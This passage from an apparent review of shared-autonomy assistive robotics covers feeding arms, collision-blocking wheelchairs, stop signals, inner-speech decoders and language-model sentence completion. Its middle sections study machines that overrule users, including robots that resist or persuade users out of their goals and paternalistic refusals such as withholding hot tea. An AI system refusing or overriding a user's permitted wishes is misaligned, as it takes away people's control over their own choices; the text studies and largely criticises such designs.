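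At home, the user could let the feeding robot work automatically, pause it or steer it himself. The robot picked up at least 80% of the bites by itself in five meals and brought at least 80% to his mouth by itself in six. He took over when it failed. When bad lighting interfered with the program that located his face, he changed the arm's waiting position so that he could bring the fork to his mouth by turning a single joint with one button press. He did not want to control everything, though. When the team discussed letting him define the obstacles around the robot, he asked them to automate that step.

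Eating with the robot took him longer, but he thought it was worthwhile because he no longer had to put up with the way other people fed him. A robot that makes most of the movements can give more control to someone who depends on a caregiver at meals. That gain does not appear in experiments whose participants could use their hands. The man had helped design the robot and co-authored the paper, so he may have been more patient with the robot than other users would be.

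Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, report a 12-day trial with a 39-year-old man. He controlled a wheeled robot through electrodes on his forearms, which picked up faint muscle signals when he attempted to move his paralysed wrists. On each of the last seven days, he had the robot bring him a drink. With direct control, the time he took fell by about 33 seconds a day. From the ninth day, he could also ask the robot to line itself up with an object he named.

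His times varied 2.3 times as much with direct control as with this help. Some of that difference probably comes from practice, since the direct-control trials began earlier, when he was still improving quickly. The help was not always faster. In one task, the program mistook a two-coloured cup for its lid, which contributed to a delay of 1.25 minutes. He learned to place objects where the camera could see them and to name them more precisely, for example as "cup with lid". A user's first impression of automation may therefore be a poor predictor of how useful it will be once they know its weaknesses.

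### Why people keep control

The simplest explanation is that users like being in control. This fits Gopinath and colleagues' uninjured participants, who reduced the help even though their performance suffered, and Goldau and colleagues' participants, who valued independence. It fits less well with the injured participants who asked for more help, or with the people who turned Collier and colleagues' dial to the maximum. When disabled users do want control, they seem to care more about deciding what happens, when and how fast than about doing the steering themselves.

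Unreliable automation explains at least as much of the preference for control. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that users tend to reject highly autonomous robots that make more errors. The man with the feeding robot switched to steering mainly when the automation failed, and people in the home interviews feared failures as well as wanting control. If distrust is the main reason, people should hand over more as the robots improve, and preferences recorded in 2010 or 2020 may not reflect what users would choose now.

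Task risk could produce the same pattern even with a reliable robot, because a rare mistake with medicine matters more than frequent mistakes with the mail. So far, the evidence for this comes from people's responses to imagined robots.

Fatigue has the opposite effect. People may enjoy steering for ten minutes in a laboratory but find it exhausting at every meal. The injured participants who asked for more help on their second task may have been getting tired, or they may have come to trust the program. The effect of novelty is equally unclear. A new user may steer because moving an arm again is exciting, or may accept help because the controls are still confusing.

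To separate these explanations, researchers would need to let disabled people use a robot at home for several weeks and choose how much control it has. The setting should be easy to change and start at a random value each day, so that researchers can distinguish a preference from a default the user never changed. The researchers would vary how often the automation fails, have people use the robot to carry both empty and full cups, and compare the settings people choose when rested with those they choose after an hour's use.

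| Explanation | Expected choice |
|---|---|
| Taste for control | Less help than the fastest setting, even with reliable automation, an empty cup and a rested user |
| Distrust | More help when the automation fails less often |
| Task risk | Less help with a full cup, at the same failure rate |
| Fatigue | More help after an hour's use |
| Novelty | A steady change over the weeks, with everything else equal |

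The same study could measure how much control is worth to each person. The researchers would slow the automatic mode until it took as long as steering, then speed it up in steps. If someone still steers when the automatic mode would save 20 seconds but switches to it when it would save 40, control of that task is worth between 20 and 40 seconds to them. An engineer could then include that value in the robot's cost function.

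## Should a machine ever overrule the user?

Even people who value control want a machine to ignore some of their signals. If a tremor jerks the joystick to the left, the wheelchair should not turn left. According to *Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics*, tremors and involuntary movements show up as a steady oscillation of the joystick or a sudden motion, which a program could look for. Filtering out these movements helps the wheelchair do what the user wants. This differs from refusing a wish that the machine has interpreted correctly, but the two can look the same to an observer because in both cases the machine doesn't follow the input.

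### Misread signals and refused wishes

Take the earlier user who wants cup B 80% of the time and each of the other cups 10%, and suppose cup A holds hot tea, cup B water and cup C juice. The robot fetches the cup with the highest score:

score = 10 × P(user wants the cup) − penalty for danger

Today the user wants tea and sends one "A". The table uses the noisy decoder and the reliable switch from that example. Juice never scores more than 1.

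| Situation | Tea | Water | Robot fetches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy decoder, no penalty | 2.5 | 6.7 | water |
| Reliable switch, no penalty | 9.2 | 0.7 | tea |
| Reliable switch, penalty of 12 for tea | −2.8 | 0.7 | water |

With the noisy decoder, the program treats the "A" as a probable misreading. With the penalty, it estimates a 92% chance that the user wants tea, but the robot fetches water anyway. An engineer can tell these cases apart by setting the probability of tea to 1 and rerunning the calculation. If the robot still fetches water, it is overruling the user.

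The difference matters most to someone who cannot easily protest. A person who can speak will say "I asked for tea" and find out what went wrong. A person with only the decoder can just send another "A". If the program took the first "A" for a misreading, the second is enough to get the tea. If the program is applying the penalty, tea can never score more than −2, and the user may wear themselves out repeating a request that cannot succeed. A carer watching this might blame the decoder or assume that the user wanted water. A better decoder would reduce misreadings but leave the penalty in place. Somebody has to justify the penalty, because it is a judgement about whether this person may have hot tea.

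### Wheelchairs that stop before a collision

The case for overruling the user is strongest when they are about to get hurt. *Exploring Powered Wheelchair Users and Their Caregivers’ Perspectives* (Kairy and Rushton, 2014) reports interviews with 12 powered wheelchair users and four caregivers. The users' accidents included falling off a kerb, falling into a ditch and hitting other people. After watching a video of a chair that could avoid obstacles and follow a planned path, half of the users said they would use one if it were available.

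Participants disagreed about whether to trust their own reactions or the chair's. A 25-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis had very good control of her chair and would have found it hard to trust a machine's reflexes over her own. A 22-year-old man with muscular dystrophy thought the chair would respond to a sudden obstacle faster than he could. Some participants wanted to choose which features their chair had. None of them had driven the chair in the video, so they were judging how they expected it to perform.

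For some people, the alternative to a powered wheelchair that sometimes overrules them is no powered wheelchair. How, Wang and Mihailidis (2013), in *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments*, write that many institutions ban powered wheelchairs because residents with cognitive impairments might hurt themselves or others. Their own system uses a camera to divide the view ahead into left, centre and right zones. If an obstacle is close by in one zone, the system blocks movement in that direction only, until the zone is clear. When the chair has been stopped for about two seconds, a voice suggests a way out, such as "try turning left".

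Two older adults with cognitive impairments completed an obstacle course with and without the system. It limited their collisions and made driving feel less demanding, but they were no faster. Two people are too few to show how well it would work for others. The design is a good example of restraint because it blocks one direction and lets the driver choose any other.

Preventing collisions may not be enough to get someone where they want to go. How and colleagues summarise a trial of another wheelchair, CARMEN, with 18 people who had physical or cognitive disabilities. Some could not finish a household course when the chair only prevented collisions, but everyone finished when it also shared the steering. Users with high cognitive ability may have resisted the help, though.

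Safety stops also make mistakes. An earlier chair with a touch-sensitive skirt sometimes stopped for bumps in the floor and missed objects above the skirt. Even with a perfect sensor, a chair that always stops 70 centimetres from an obstacle prevents its user from pulling up to a table.

### A robot that estimates how willing its user is

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) goes beyond preventing accidents and describes a robot arm that tries to change the user's mind. For example, the user steers toward the left of two bottles, but the robot rates the one on the right as the better choice, perhaps because the left one is too heavy. The robot keeps moving toward the bottle on the right if the user seems willing to switch, but goes to the left one if the user insists.

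The program estimates the user's *adaptability*, the probability a that they will switch to the robot's goal once they see where it is heading:

P(user switches to the robot's goal) = a

P(user keeps their own goal) = 1 − a

In the paper, α stands for adaptability, not the arbitration weight. The program considers five values of α, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and updates their probabilities using Bayes' rule. It assumes that people react only to the robot's latest move.

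In this system, only the program moves the arm, and the joystick just gives it information. A program that maximised only the task reward would therefore ignore the user entirely, so Nikolaidis and colleagues added a penalty for disagreement. The better bottle earns 11 points and the user's bottle 10, and the robot loses 0.32 points for each step on which it appears to pursue a different goal from the user's. After more than three such steps, it has lost more than the one point it could gain by choosing the better bottle.

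Suppose all five values of a start out equally likely, so that the average is 0.5, and the program knows that the user began by wanting the left bottle. The robot moves right and the user keeps pushing left. The average falls like this:

| Pushes to the left | Perfectly clear signal | Signal read correctly 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| one | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| two | 0.17 | 0.40 |

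The update that keeps the robot from overreacting to a stray push also gives less weight to a deliberate one. People with noisy signals therefore have to resist for longer before the program treats their pushes as deliberate, even though each push takes them more effort.

Fifty-one people from the local community tested the system on a real robot arm. The team asked each person which of two bottles they wanted the robot to take first, then made the other bottle the better goal. One group used the adaptive robot, another used a robot that followed the user, and a third used one that always went for the better bottle. Everyone did the task three times.

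With the adaptive robot, nine of 16 participants ended up going for the bottle they had not chosen, and 12 did so at least once. With the robot that followed the user, only two of 17 ever changed. People trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that ignored them (p = 0.010). Trust did not differ significantly between the adaptive robot and the one that followed the user, although a difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

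The adaptive robot scored higher on performance than the one that followed the user, but only because the team had awarded 11 points for one bottle and 10 for the other. The bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and participants may have had little reason to prefer either. It's much less clear that someone who wanted tea would be as happy to end up with water. The study therefore shows that a robot can use its movements to persuade people to give up a weak preference, without losing much of their trust.

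Nikolaidis and colleagues also give a better example, in which the user steers the gripper into an unstable grasp. The robot could overrule the user's method by correcting the grasp and still get them the bottle they want, but steering toward another bottle would replace their goal.

### When disobedience serves the user

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out when a robot can serve someone better by disobeying. In their model, a person gives an order at each step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The person knows what they value, but the robot has to learn it from the orders. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features:

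reward(action) = θ₁ × feature 1 + θ₂ × feature 2 + …

For a drink, the features might be temperature and sweetness, and the weights θ describe how much this person cares about each. The person is noisily rational, so some orders are mistakes. The robot's *autonomy advantage* is what the person gains from its judgement:

advantage = average reward of the robot's action − average reward of the ordered action

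A robot's advantage is the extra reward it earns compared with always obeying, so an obedient robot has an advantage of zero. The best possible robot averages over the reward weights that its evidence leaves possible, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. It cannot do worse on average than an obedient robot, because it can always choose to follow the order. Milli and colleagues proved that it does better unless the person never makes a mistake. People who make more mistakes can eventually gain more from such a robot, but it takes longer to learn what they value because their orders are poorer evidence.

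The result depends on the robot having the right features. Suppose a user orders tea 80% of the time and water 20% of the time. If the user always wants tea and orders water by mistake, a robot that always brings tea will be right every time, and an obedient one will be right 80% of the time. But suppose the user orders water whenever they have to take a pill, and the robot's model leaves pills out. The orders are the same as before, but now the obedient robot is always right, and the one that always brings tea is right only 80% of the time.

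Suppose a user sometimes orders water by mistake when they want tea. If both errors are equally bad, always bringing tea is better than following the order only when more than half of the orders for water are mistakes. If refusing a real request for water is twice as bad as bringing water ordered by mistake, more than two thirds must be mistakes.

A robot with too few features may be unable to represent what someone wants. If it scores drinks using only a weight on temperature, either the hottest or the coldest will always score highest, so it will never bring lukewarm tea, however often the user orders it. As with the earlier problem of a goal missing from the list, more signals don't help.

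In simulations, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few. They also propose having the robot obey its first ten orders and check, separately for each, whether any weights for its features would make that order the best choice. If it often finds none, its model probably lacks something and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, this check helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

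Several other assumptions favour disobedience: the person's values never change, the person doesn't adjust their orders to the robot's behaviour, and the reward depends only on what happens. The last assumption means that being overruled does not in itself make the person worse off. The people in the previous section who wanted to decide what happened, and when, would disagree with that.

The theorem also supports less overruling than it seems to, because its robot may override an order only to give the person more of what that person values. In the model, a decoder's errors would have the same effect as the person's own slips, so much of what the paper calls disobedience would be the correction of misread signals. By this standard, the penalty for tea in the earlier example would be justified only if it reflected how much the user minds being scalded, rather than how much a manufacturer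 or a worried relative minds the user being scalded.

### Robot-mediated paternalism

Disabled people have long experience of others deciding what is good for them. *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) defines *robot-mediated paternalism* as using a robot in an action meant to benefit someone who does not know the action's aim or does not want it. The paper avoids the phrase "robot paternalism" because people design the robot and are responsible for how it behaves. It singles out robotic wheelchairs, which can easily override users who depend on them to get about.

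In one example, a woman named María has had a stroke and lives alone. Her son, who lives several hours away, offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts. She dislikes the idea and wants to look after herself. Imposing the robot on her would be paternalistic, and so would each alert it sent without her consent. A machine can therefore act against a person's will even if it correctly carries out every command they give.

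Ghosh and colleagues use the term *ableist paternalism* for interference whose only justification is that the person is disabled. One test is whether the same rule would seem acceptable for everybody. Many cars brake automatically before a collision, whoever is driving, so a wheelchair that does the same is not singling out disabled people. But few people would accept a kettle that wouldn't boil water because it might scald them, so a robot that won't make tea for a disabled user for that reason would fail the test.

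Ghosh and colleagues accept that good care can sometimes mean overriding a decision, for instance when someone with dementia is in danger. But trouble moving or speaking is not evidence of trouble deciding. A noisy signal can make a clear wish look confused, and a designer who mistakes the noise for confusion may add protection the user doesn't need.

### Rights, will and preferences

Article 12 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* deals with a similar problem in law. It gives disabled people *legal capacity* on an equal basis with others, meaning they can hold rights and act on them, for example by signing a contract. States must provide the support people need to do so. They must also set up safeguards to ensure that measures affecting legal capacity respect the person's "rights, will and preferences", are proportional, last for the shortest time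 possible and undergo regular independent review.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) interprets this as a demand to replace *substitute decision-making*, in which someone else decides based on what they believe is in the person's best interests, with *supported decision-making*. The supporter may explain the options or help the person communicate, but the person decides. The person may refuse support at any time and has a right to take risks and make mistakes. An unusual way of communicating must not prevent anyone from getting support, even if very few people understand it.

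The Committee has held to this position. According to the International Disability Alliance (2025), it told North Korea in 2025 to abolish guardianship and all other substituted decision-making, after criticising a law under which people with disabilities "in physical function" act through parents or guardians in civil legal matters.

The convention's principles can guide a designer, even though it binds only states and doesn't mention robots, and fetching a cup is not a legal act. A machine acts like a supporter when it suggests drinks and waits for an answer, and like a guardian when it withholds tea for the user's own good. The comparison is weaker for a wheelchair that stops at the top of a staircase, because there may be no time to ask the user.

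The hardest cases are when nobody can tell what the person wants. The Committee says that the "best interpretation of will and preferences" must then replace a judgement about best interests. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, points out that this phrase is ambiguous. Many writers take "best" to mean most accurate, and goal inference also aims for the most accurate interpretation.

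Skowron objects that interpreting people also changes them. Offering someone a new option may create a preference they did not have before, which can be acceptable, but wearing down their confidence until they agree is not. He therefore wants to judge interpretation by the person's rights as well as by its accuracy. Accuracy would not have been enough to judge the case of Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot, which resisted participants until many of them steered toward its bottle. A program reading their signals at the end would have correctly reported that they were heading for that bottle, but not that the robot's resistance had caused the change.

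Lawyers also disagree about how different the two standards are. English law requires decisions for people who lack mental capacity to be in their best interests. *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* notes that the decision-maker must consider the person's wishes and feelings, but that this does not satisfy the Committee, which has not explained precisely what either standard means. *At the Interface Between Paradigms* calls "best interests" an unfortunate name for a test that is more nuanced than it sounds and partly agrees with the convention. For a machine, the standards differ in practice when a signal is unclear. It can infer the person's most likely wish from their past choices, or it can do what a designer considers safest. The second option may sometimes be sensible, but nobody should describe it as the user's choice.

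### Rules for refusing

A designer could let the machine block a movement only when it would cause immediate physical harm. The wheelchair developed by How and colleagues comes close to this rule. It blocks only the dangerous direction and stops blocking it once the way is clear, which also fits the spirit of Article 12's safeguards. The rule needs no estimate of what the user wants, so it works equally well whether the user's signals are clear or noisy, and users can learn to predict it.

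The difficulty is deciding what counts as danger. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), residents, relatives and the other groups consulted agreed that a resident's autonomy should come before care. A robot might encourage someone to attend therapy, but it ultimately had to accept a refusal. When autonomy conflicted with safety, however, one participant put safety first. A machine could reasonably overrule the user to prevent harm that is severe and about to happen, or harm to someone else. That would include driving into a pedestrian but not most requests for a cup of tea.

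Users could also set their own limits in advance. Someone whose tremor gets worse in the evening might tell the robot not to pour boiling water after eight o'clock. This is still a restriction, but the user has chosen it, just as some of Kairy and Rushton's participants wanted to choose their chair's features. The Committee also supports advance planning and wants the person to decide when an instruction takes effect and ends.

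Users need a way to lift the limit when they change their minds, but if a single signal can lift it, so can a single misreading. If the robot required three matching signals in a row, three unrelated signals from the noisy decoder would lift the limit by accident only once in 125 attempts. However, a user who wanted to lift the limit would need about nine signals on average. That much effort may be acceptable when the limit concerns boiling water, but it would be unreasonable for a limit on biscuits.

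A third rule is that the machine must explain every refusal and make clear whether it failed to understand the request or understood and refused. It should ask "Did you want tea?" when the signal is unclear, and say "You asked for tea, but you told me not to pour hot drinks after eight" when the signal is clear. The wheelchair in How and colleagues' study suggests a direction but does not give a reason. One of Kairy and Rushton's participants asked for a warning sound as the chair approached an obstacle.

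Explaining a refusal does not justify it, and an explanation helps less when the user cannot reply. Explanations work best when the machine refuses only for physical dangers on a short list that applies to everyone, or for limits the user has set. A user who knows why the machine refused can stop repeating "A" and ask someone to change the limit, if the machine gives them a way to ask.

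## Can the user see what the machine assumes and stop it?

Even a machine that may never refuse an order can leave its user with little real authority. Suppose a robot arm sets off for the wrong cup. The user has to notice the mistake and send a signal, and the decoder has to recognise that signal. The arm keeps moving all the while, so

distance travelled = speed × (time to notice + time to recognise the signal)

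If a user takes two seconds to notice a mistake and the robot takes three more to recognise the stop signal, a robot moving at 10 centimetres a second travels half a metre before it responds, and may already have spilled the user's tea. Showing the user what the robot has inferred shortens the first delay, and a better stop signal shortens the second. People with noisy signals also need protection from the robot starting to move when they haven't asked for anything.

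### Movements that reveal the goal

When two objects stand close together, an efficient path toward one looks much like a path toward the other. The user cannot tell whether the robot has the right goal and keeps steering to be safe. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu and colleagues have the robot exaggerate its movement so that the user can see which object it is heading for. They score each possible movement like this:

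legibility = log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | most easily confused goal)

The probabilities come from the noisily rational model, so they describe how likely a user with each goal would be to make that movement. The robot then picks the movement with the highest value of

λ × legibility − remaining distance to the inferred goal

where λ sets how much legibility matters. When λ is zero, the robot takes the shortest path.

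Suppose two cups stand 8 centimetres apart and the hand is 40 centimetres in front of the point midway between them. Each centimetre the hand moves straight toward the left cup brings it 1 centimetre closer to that cup and 0.98 centimetres closer to the other. If the hand veers a further 30 degrees to the left, each centimetre brings it 0.87 centimetres closer to the left cup and 0.75 centimetres closer to the right. The difference grows from 0.02 to 0.12 centimetres, so the movement is about six times as legible, but the hand makes 13% less progress toward the left cup.

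Twenty people tried the method in a simulation with two goals close together. Halfway through each trial, the program paused so they could report whether they thought the robot had understood them and which goal they thought it had inferred.

| Weight on legibility (λ) | Thought the robot had understood | Named the inferred goal correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 54% |
| 5 | 96% | 96% |
| 10 | 99% | 99% |

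With the shortest path, participants were little better than chance at naming the goal. A moderate weight was enough to fix this, and some participants found the highest weight too assertive.

Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible movement raised their average rating of how intuitive the robot was from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10, and they put 27% less effort into steering. Trials took 12% longer, at 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9.

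The results are less informative about catching errors, because Liu and colleagues did not specifically test cases in which the robot was confident and wrong. The robot's share of the movement starts at 0.4 and rises to as much as 0.8 as it becomes more confident and gets closer to the goal. A confident mistake would therefore be easier to see but harder to steer against. Letting go of the joystick would make things worse, because the robot then takes full control and continues to the wrong object.

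### Boxes on a screen and spoken labels

A screen or a voice can reveal the inferred goal without changing the arm's path. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, added four kinds of feedback to their earlier camera-based assistant:

- a box on a tablet around the object the robot had inferred
- boxes around all the candidate objects, with their names and probabilities
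- a voice that named the inferred object whenever it changed
- a voice that also read out the probability of every object above 40%

Twenty-five people from a university campus used a hand-held controller to put groceries on shelves and sort recycling on a cluttered table. They also did both tasks with direct control and with the assistant but without feedback.

Compared with the assistant alone, all four kinds of feedback increased the share of time in which the robot had the right goal and reduced how often its inferred goal changed. The program inferred goals the same way throughout, so the improvement must have come from participants steering differently once they knew what to correct. The four kinds did not differ significantly on either measure, which suggests naming the most likely object is enough.

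However, only the single box raised trust significantly, and only in the sorting task. For shelving, 52% of participants liked the boxes with probabilities best, but for sorting only 16% did, and 48% preferred the single box. Few people wanted a voice reading out probabilities, and one participant was too distracted by it to concentrate.

These participants could correct a wrong guess with a push of the thumb. Someone who needs several signals to change the robot's estimate would notice the error just as soon but take much longer to correct it.

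### Displays for people who steer with their eyes

A display causes more problems when the user also gives input with their eyes. To read a tablet, the user has to look away from the objects, and the program may mistake that look for a command, which is the Midas touch problem again.

Highlighting the objects themselves, for instance in an augmented-reality headset, means the user doesn't have to look at a tablet, but it can reinforce a mistake. Suppose the robot highlights cup B when the user wants cup A, and the user glances at the highlight in surprise. If the program gives that glance the same weight as a "B" from the earlier three-cup decoder, the odds of cup B against cup A triple, even though the highlight caused the glance.

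The program could ignore looks at an object for a second after highlighting it, although this would also delay a real selection. A single spoken word avoids the problem. Some of Belsare and colleagues' participants preferred the voice that named only the inferred object, because they could keep their eyes on the task. Legible movement needs no separate display either, but the user still has to watch the arm. The program must not count that as interest in an object behind the arm. Participants in both studies steered by hand, so researchers still need to test these ideas with people who steer by gaze.

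### How far the arm travels before it stops

Once the user notices a mistake, the remaining delay depends on how reliably the machine detects a stop signal. Suppose a decoder recognises the signal with probability 0.7 in each second that the user keeps sending it. The chance that it still hasn't recognised the signal after n seconds is 0.3ⁿ.

| Time | Chance that the arm has stopped | Distance at 10 cm per second |
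|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 70% | 10 cm |
| 2 seconds | 91% | 20 cm |
| 3 seconds | 97% | 30 cm |

The user needs three seconds to pass 95%, and the arm travels 30 centimetres in that time. Liu and colleagues limited their arm to 5 centimetres a second, but it would still cover 15 centimetres, nearly twice the distance between their two boxes.

The calculation also assumes that the decoder's misses are independent from one second to the next. If a loose electrode caused the first miss, it will probably cause the next one too, and the arm will travel further than calculated.

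An engineer can make the detector more sensitive, but it will then mistake more of the user's other activity for a stop signal. Suppose the decoder has three settings:

| Stop signal detected, per second | False stops, per second | Distance before 95% is passed | Chance of a false stop in a 20-second reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 50 cm | 2% |
| 70% | 1% | 30 cm | 18% |
| 90% | 5% | 20 cm | 64% |

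The best sensitivity setting depends on what happens after a false stop. If the arm pauses for a second and then carries on unless the signal continues, the most sensitive setting adds only about a second to the reach. But if the user has to select the cup again, the same setting could make the arm unusable. When the arm stops, it should also hold still and keep its grip, since opening the gripper could drop the cup in the user's lap.

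### Other ways to stop an arm

A separate stop switch is the best remedy for anyone who can work one. If a reliable signal, such as the jaw clench in *NOIR 2.0*, stopped the arm within half a second, the arm would travel only 5 centimetres in that time. But the switch needs a reliable movement of its own, and people with the weakest signals may have none to spare.

An arm that moves only while the user keeps signalling needs no stop signal. The arm in Collier and colleagues' study worked this way. If the user tires or an electrode comes loose, the arm stops, which is usually the safer failure. But a noisy decoder will also stop it when the user wants to go on. If the decoder recognises "go" in 70% of seconds, ten seconds of movement takes about 14 seconds, with only a 3% chance of no interruption. The program could wait for two missed seconds in a row before stopping, but then a deliberate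 stop would also take at least two seconds. Signalling continuously is also tiring.

Muelling and colleagues used disagreement between user and machine to shift control toward the user. Disagreement can also be used to stop the arm. Suppose the arm stops after two signals in a row for cups other than the one it is approaching. With the three-cup decoder, the first two signals would stop the arm 64% of the time if it was heading for the wrong cup and 16% of the time if it was heading for the right one. Returning control at that point helps people who can steer the arm. For everyone else, the arm should stay where it is and offer a choice of cups.

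*Slower movement under doubt* requires no input from the user. If the nearest glass is 12 centimetres away and the program takes three seconds to detect a stop signal, the arm should move at no more than 4 centimetres a second. But the arm will not slow down if the program assigns a high probability to the wrong goal, as in the earlier spoon example. A fixed speed limit near glasses and faces would also protect the user then.

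The brain's response to errors could be used to stop the arm before the user does anything deliberate. *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019) tested whether a program could detect this response in EEG at any moment during a movement. Fifteen volunteers steered a robot arm by sliding one hand across a table. In 30% of trials, the program cut off their control and raised the robot's hand by 5 centimetres. The detector detected the error in 70% of these trials, mostly within a second, and then returned control to the volunteer.

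It also gave false alarms in 13.2% of the trials without an error. Those trials lasted about two seconds each, so there was roughly one false alarm for every 15 seconds of movement. At that rate, about three out of four 20-second reaches would include at least one false alarm.

The conditions made errors easier to detect. The volunteers kept their eyes on the target, which someone who steers by gaze cannot always do, and a sudden stop and lift is more startling than a slow drift toward the wrong cup. The detector also has to learn from examples of errors, which take time to collect. The detector in *Towards unlocking motor control in spinal cord injured* had only 22 examples from each participant.

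There is less evidence from disabled people. Usama, Niazi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Trial Classification of Error-Related Potentials in People with Motor Disabilities*, looked for these responses in 43 people with cerebral palsy, an amputation or a stroke, but analysed the recordings afterwards rather than using them to stop a machine. For now, an error response seems more suitable for pausing the machine briefly than as the user's only way to stop it.

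### Recognising that no command is intended

If the system misses a start command, the user usually only has to try again, but a missed stop command may cause an injury. The detector for start commands can therefore be much stricter than the one for stop commands. It also has to recognise when the user is at rest, because a decoder whose only options are cups A, B and C will select one even if the user is asleep.

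*NeuroCommitSSM* (Sultan, Sangani and colleagues, 2026) combines EEG, muscle signals and eye tracking to decide when a robot arm should start. The program uses two-second stretches of these signals to estimate whether the person is acting or resting and to calculate a readiness score between 0 and 1. It issues a start command only if the person appears to be acting and the score stays above an upper threshold for several estimates in a row. It resets only when the score falls below a lower threshold, so small fluctuations do not switch the command on and off. The arm then starts only if the camera can locate the target and the planner has found a safe path.

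The team recorded 32 adults doing five tasks, such as picking up a clock or switching on a fan. The program made 0.75 false starts per 1,000 stretches of rest, or about one every five and a half minutes, since a new stretch began every quarter of a second. But it detected a command in only about 30% of trials. One comparison method detected a command in 85% of trials but made about nine times as many false starts.

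With EEG alone, the program detected a command in 18% of trials, so a person with no usable muscle signals or eye tracking might need five or six attempts per command. That could be acceptable if it prevents a robot arm from moving unasked beside someone's face, but not for calling a carer.

Sultan and colleagues also replayed recorded signals from 42 trials through a real arm. The arm started during rest once with all the checks in place and five times with the readiness score alone. With only the camera's checks, it started during rest in every trial, because those checks establish only that the arm can reach the target. Nobody controlled the arm live, and the team has not yet tested the system with people who have motor impairments.

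### Private thoughts and imagined passwords

A communication aid that starts by mistake may say aloud something the user only meant to think. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, investigated this with four people who had electrodes implanted in the motor cortex, three with ALS and one who had had a stroke. When participants imagined saying a word, their brain activity resembled a weaker version of the activity seen when they tried to say it.

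A device that decodes imagined speech would spare people the effort of trying to talk. Three participants used one in real time and preferred it to attempted speech. With a 50-word vocabulary, it got 14% to 33% of the words wrong. Two of the participants also tried it with a 125,000-word vocabulary, and it got 26% to 54% wrong.

To test whether a decoder could pick up thoughts that people had not meant to share, the team asked two participants to count shapes of a certain colour in a grid. The instructions did not mention inner speech. The team ran the recordings through a decoder that could output only the numbers from one to twenty, each independently of the one before. For both participants, the decoded numbers tended to rise as the count went on.

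The same two people also responded to prompts such as thinking of a favourite film quote. The decoder produced more words then than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of its output was gibberish. Even when they were clearing their minds, it produced about five words per trial. Goldman (2025) reports in *Study of promising speech-enabling interface offers hope for restoring communication* that Frank Willett, the study's senior author, expects that any inner speech leaking from current devices would probably be garbled. Garbled output can still interrupt a conversation, even if it reveals little of what the user is thinking.

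Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards, the first for devices that decode attempted speech. The team trained a decoder on both attempted and imagined sentences and labelled the imagined ones as silence. In recordings from three people, the decoder largely ignored imagined sentences and decoded attempted ones about as well as before. This is possible because trying to speak changes brain activity in a way that imagining speech does not. The team found this difference in all four participants, including a man who could move only his eyes. They have not yet tested the training in live use.

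The second safeguard, for devices that decode imagined speech, is a password. The device outputs nothing until it recognises the imagined phrase "chittychittybangbang", which few people would think by accident. One participant tested it live in 80 trials, half of them with the password. The device responded correctly in 79, counting silence as correct when there was no password. After recognising the password, it got 43% of the words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary.

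Forty trials without the password are too few to show that the device would stay locked all day. Even if it never unlocked by mistake in those trials, it could still do so on as many as 7% of sentences. The participant was also imagining sentences from a screen, which is different from letting her mind wander.

A long password is suitable for starting a device, when a few seconds' delay does little harm, but it would be too slow to interrupt one that is already saying the wrong thing. The user needs either a much shorter stop signal or a chance to check the text before the device speaks, though correcting the text takes effort.

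## Whose words are they when a model completes the sentence?

Checking a sentence before the device speaks it helps only if the user has the time and energy to change it. Someone who types two words a minute may let a sentence pass because it is close enough. Language models make this more common, because they can turn a few letters into a fluent sentence that differs slightly from what the user meant. A listener will usually take the wrong sentence as the user's own, because the mistake isn't visible the way it is when a robot arm brings the wrong cup.

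### From the next letter to the whole reply

Letter prediction, the most modest kind of help, makes likely letters easier to select. Choosing among 26 letters and a space takes 4.75 bits if all are equally likely. With prediction, an efficient interface needs only 1 bit from the user when the program gives the right letter a probability of 1 in 2, but 6 bits, more than without prediction, when the probability is 1 in 64. Common words therefore take less input and unusual ones take more, but the user still chooses every letter.

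Programs can also predict the next word. Frisch and colleagues write that large language models improve both kinds of prediction, but they expect more from "big swing" predictions, which supply several words or a whole sentence at once.

A user can enter a whole sentence by abbreviating it. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) describes *SpeakFaster*, in which the user types only the first letter of each word. "I saw him play in the bedroom" becomes "ishpitb", which takes seven keystrokes instead of 29. A language model receives these letters and the conversation so far, and returns the five sentences it rates most likely. The user selects one, and the device speaks it.

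If none of the five is right, the user can spell out some of the words, in full or in part. If only one word in a sentence is wrong, the user can replace it from a list of alternatives with the same first letter. In the worst case the user spells every word, so they can still write any sentence.

Two men with ALS who typed by gaze tried SpeakFaster. After about four hours of practice, one of them entered scripted replies at 6.5 words a minute, compared with 4.1 on his usual keyboard. In free conversation he typed 6.4 words a minute, compared with 4.4, but he entered so few sentences that the difference could be due to chance. The other man averaged 10.4 words a minute over 27 phrases in test conversations, compared with 8.1 in his daily life.

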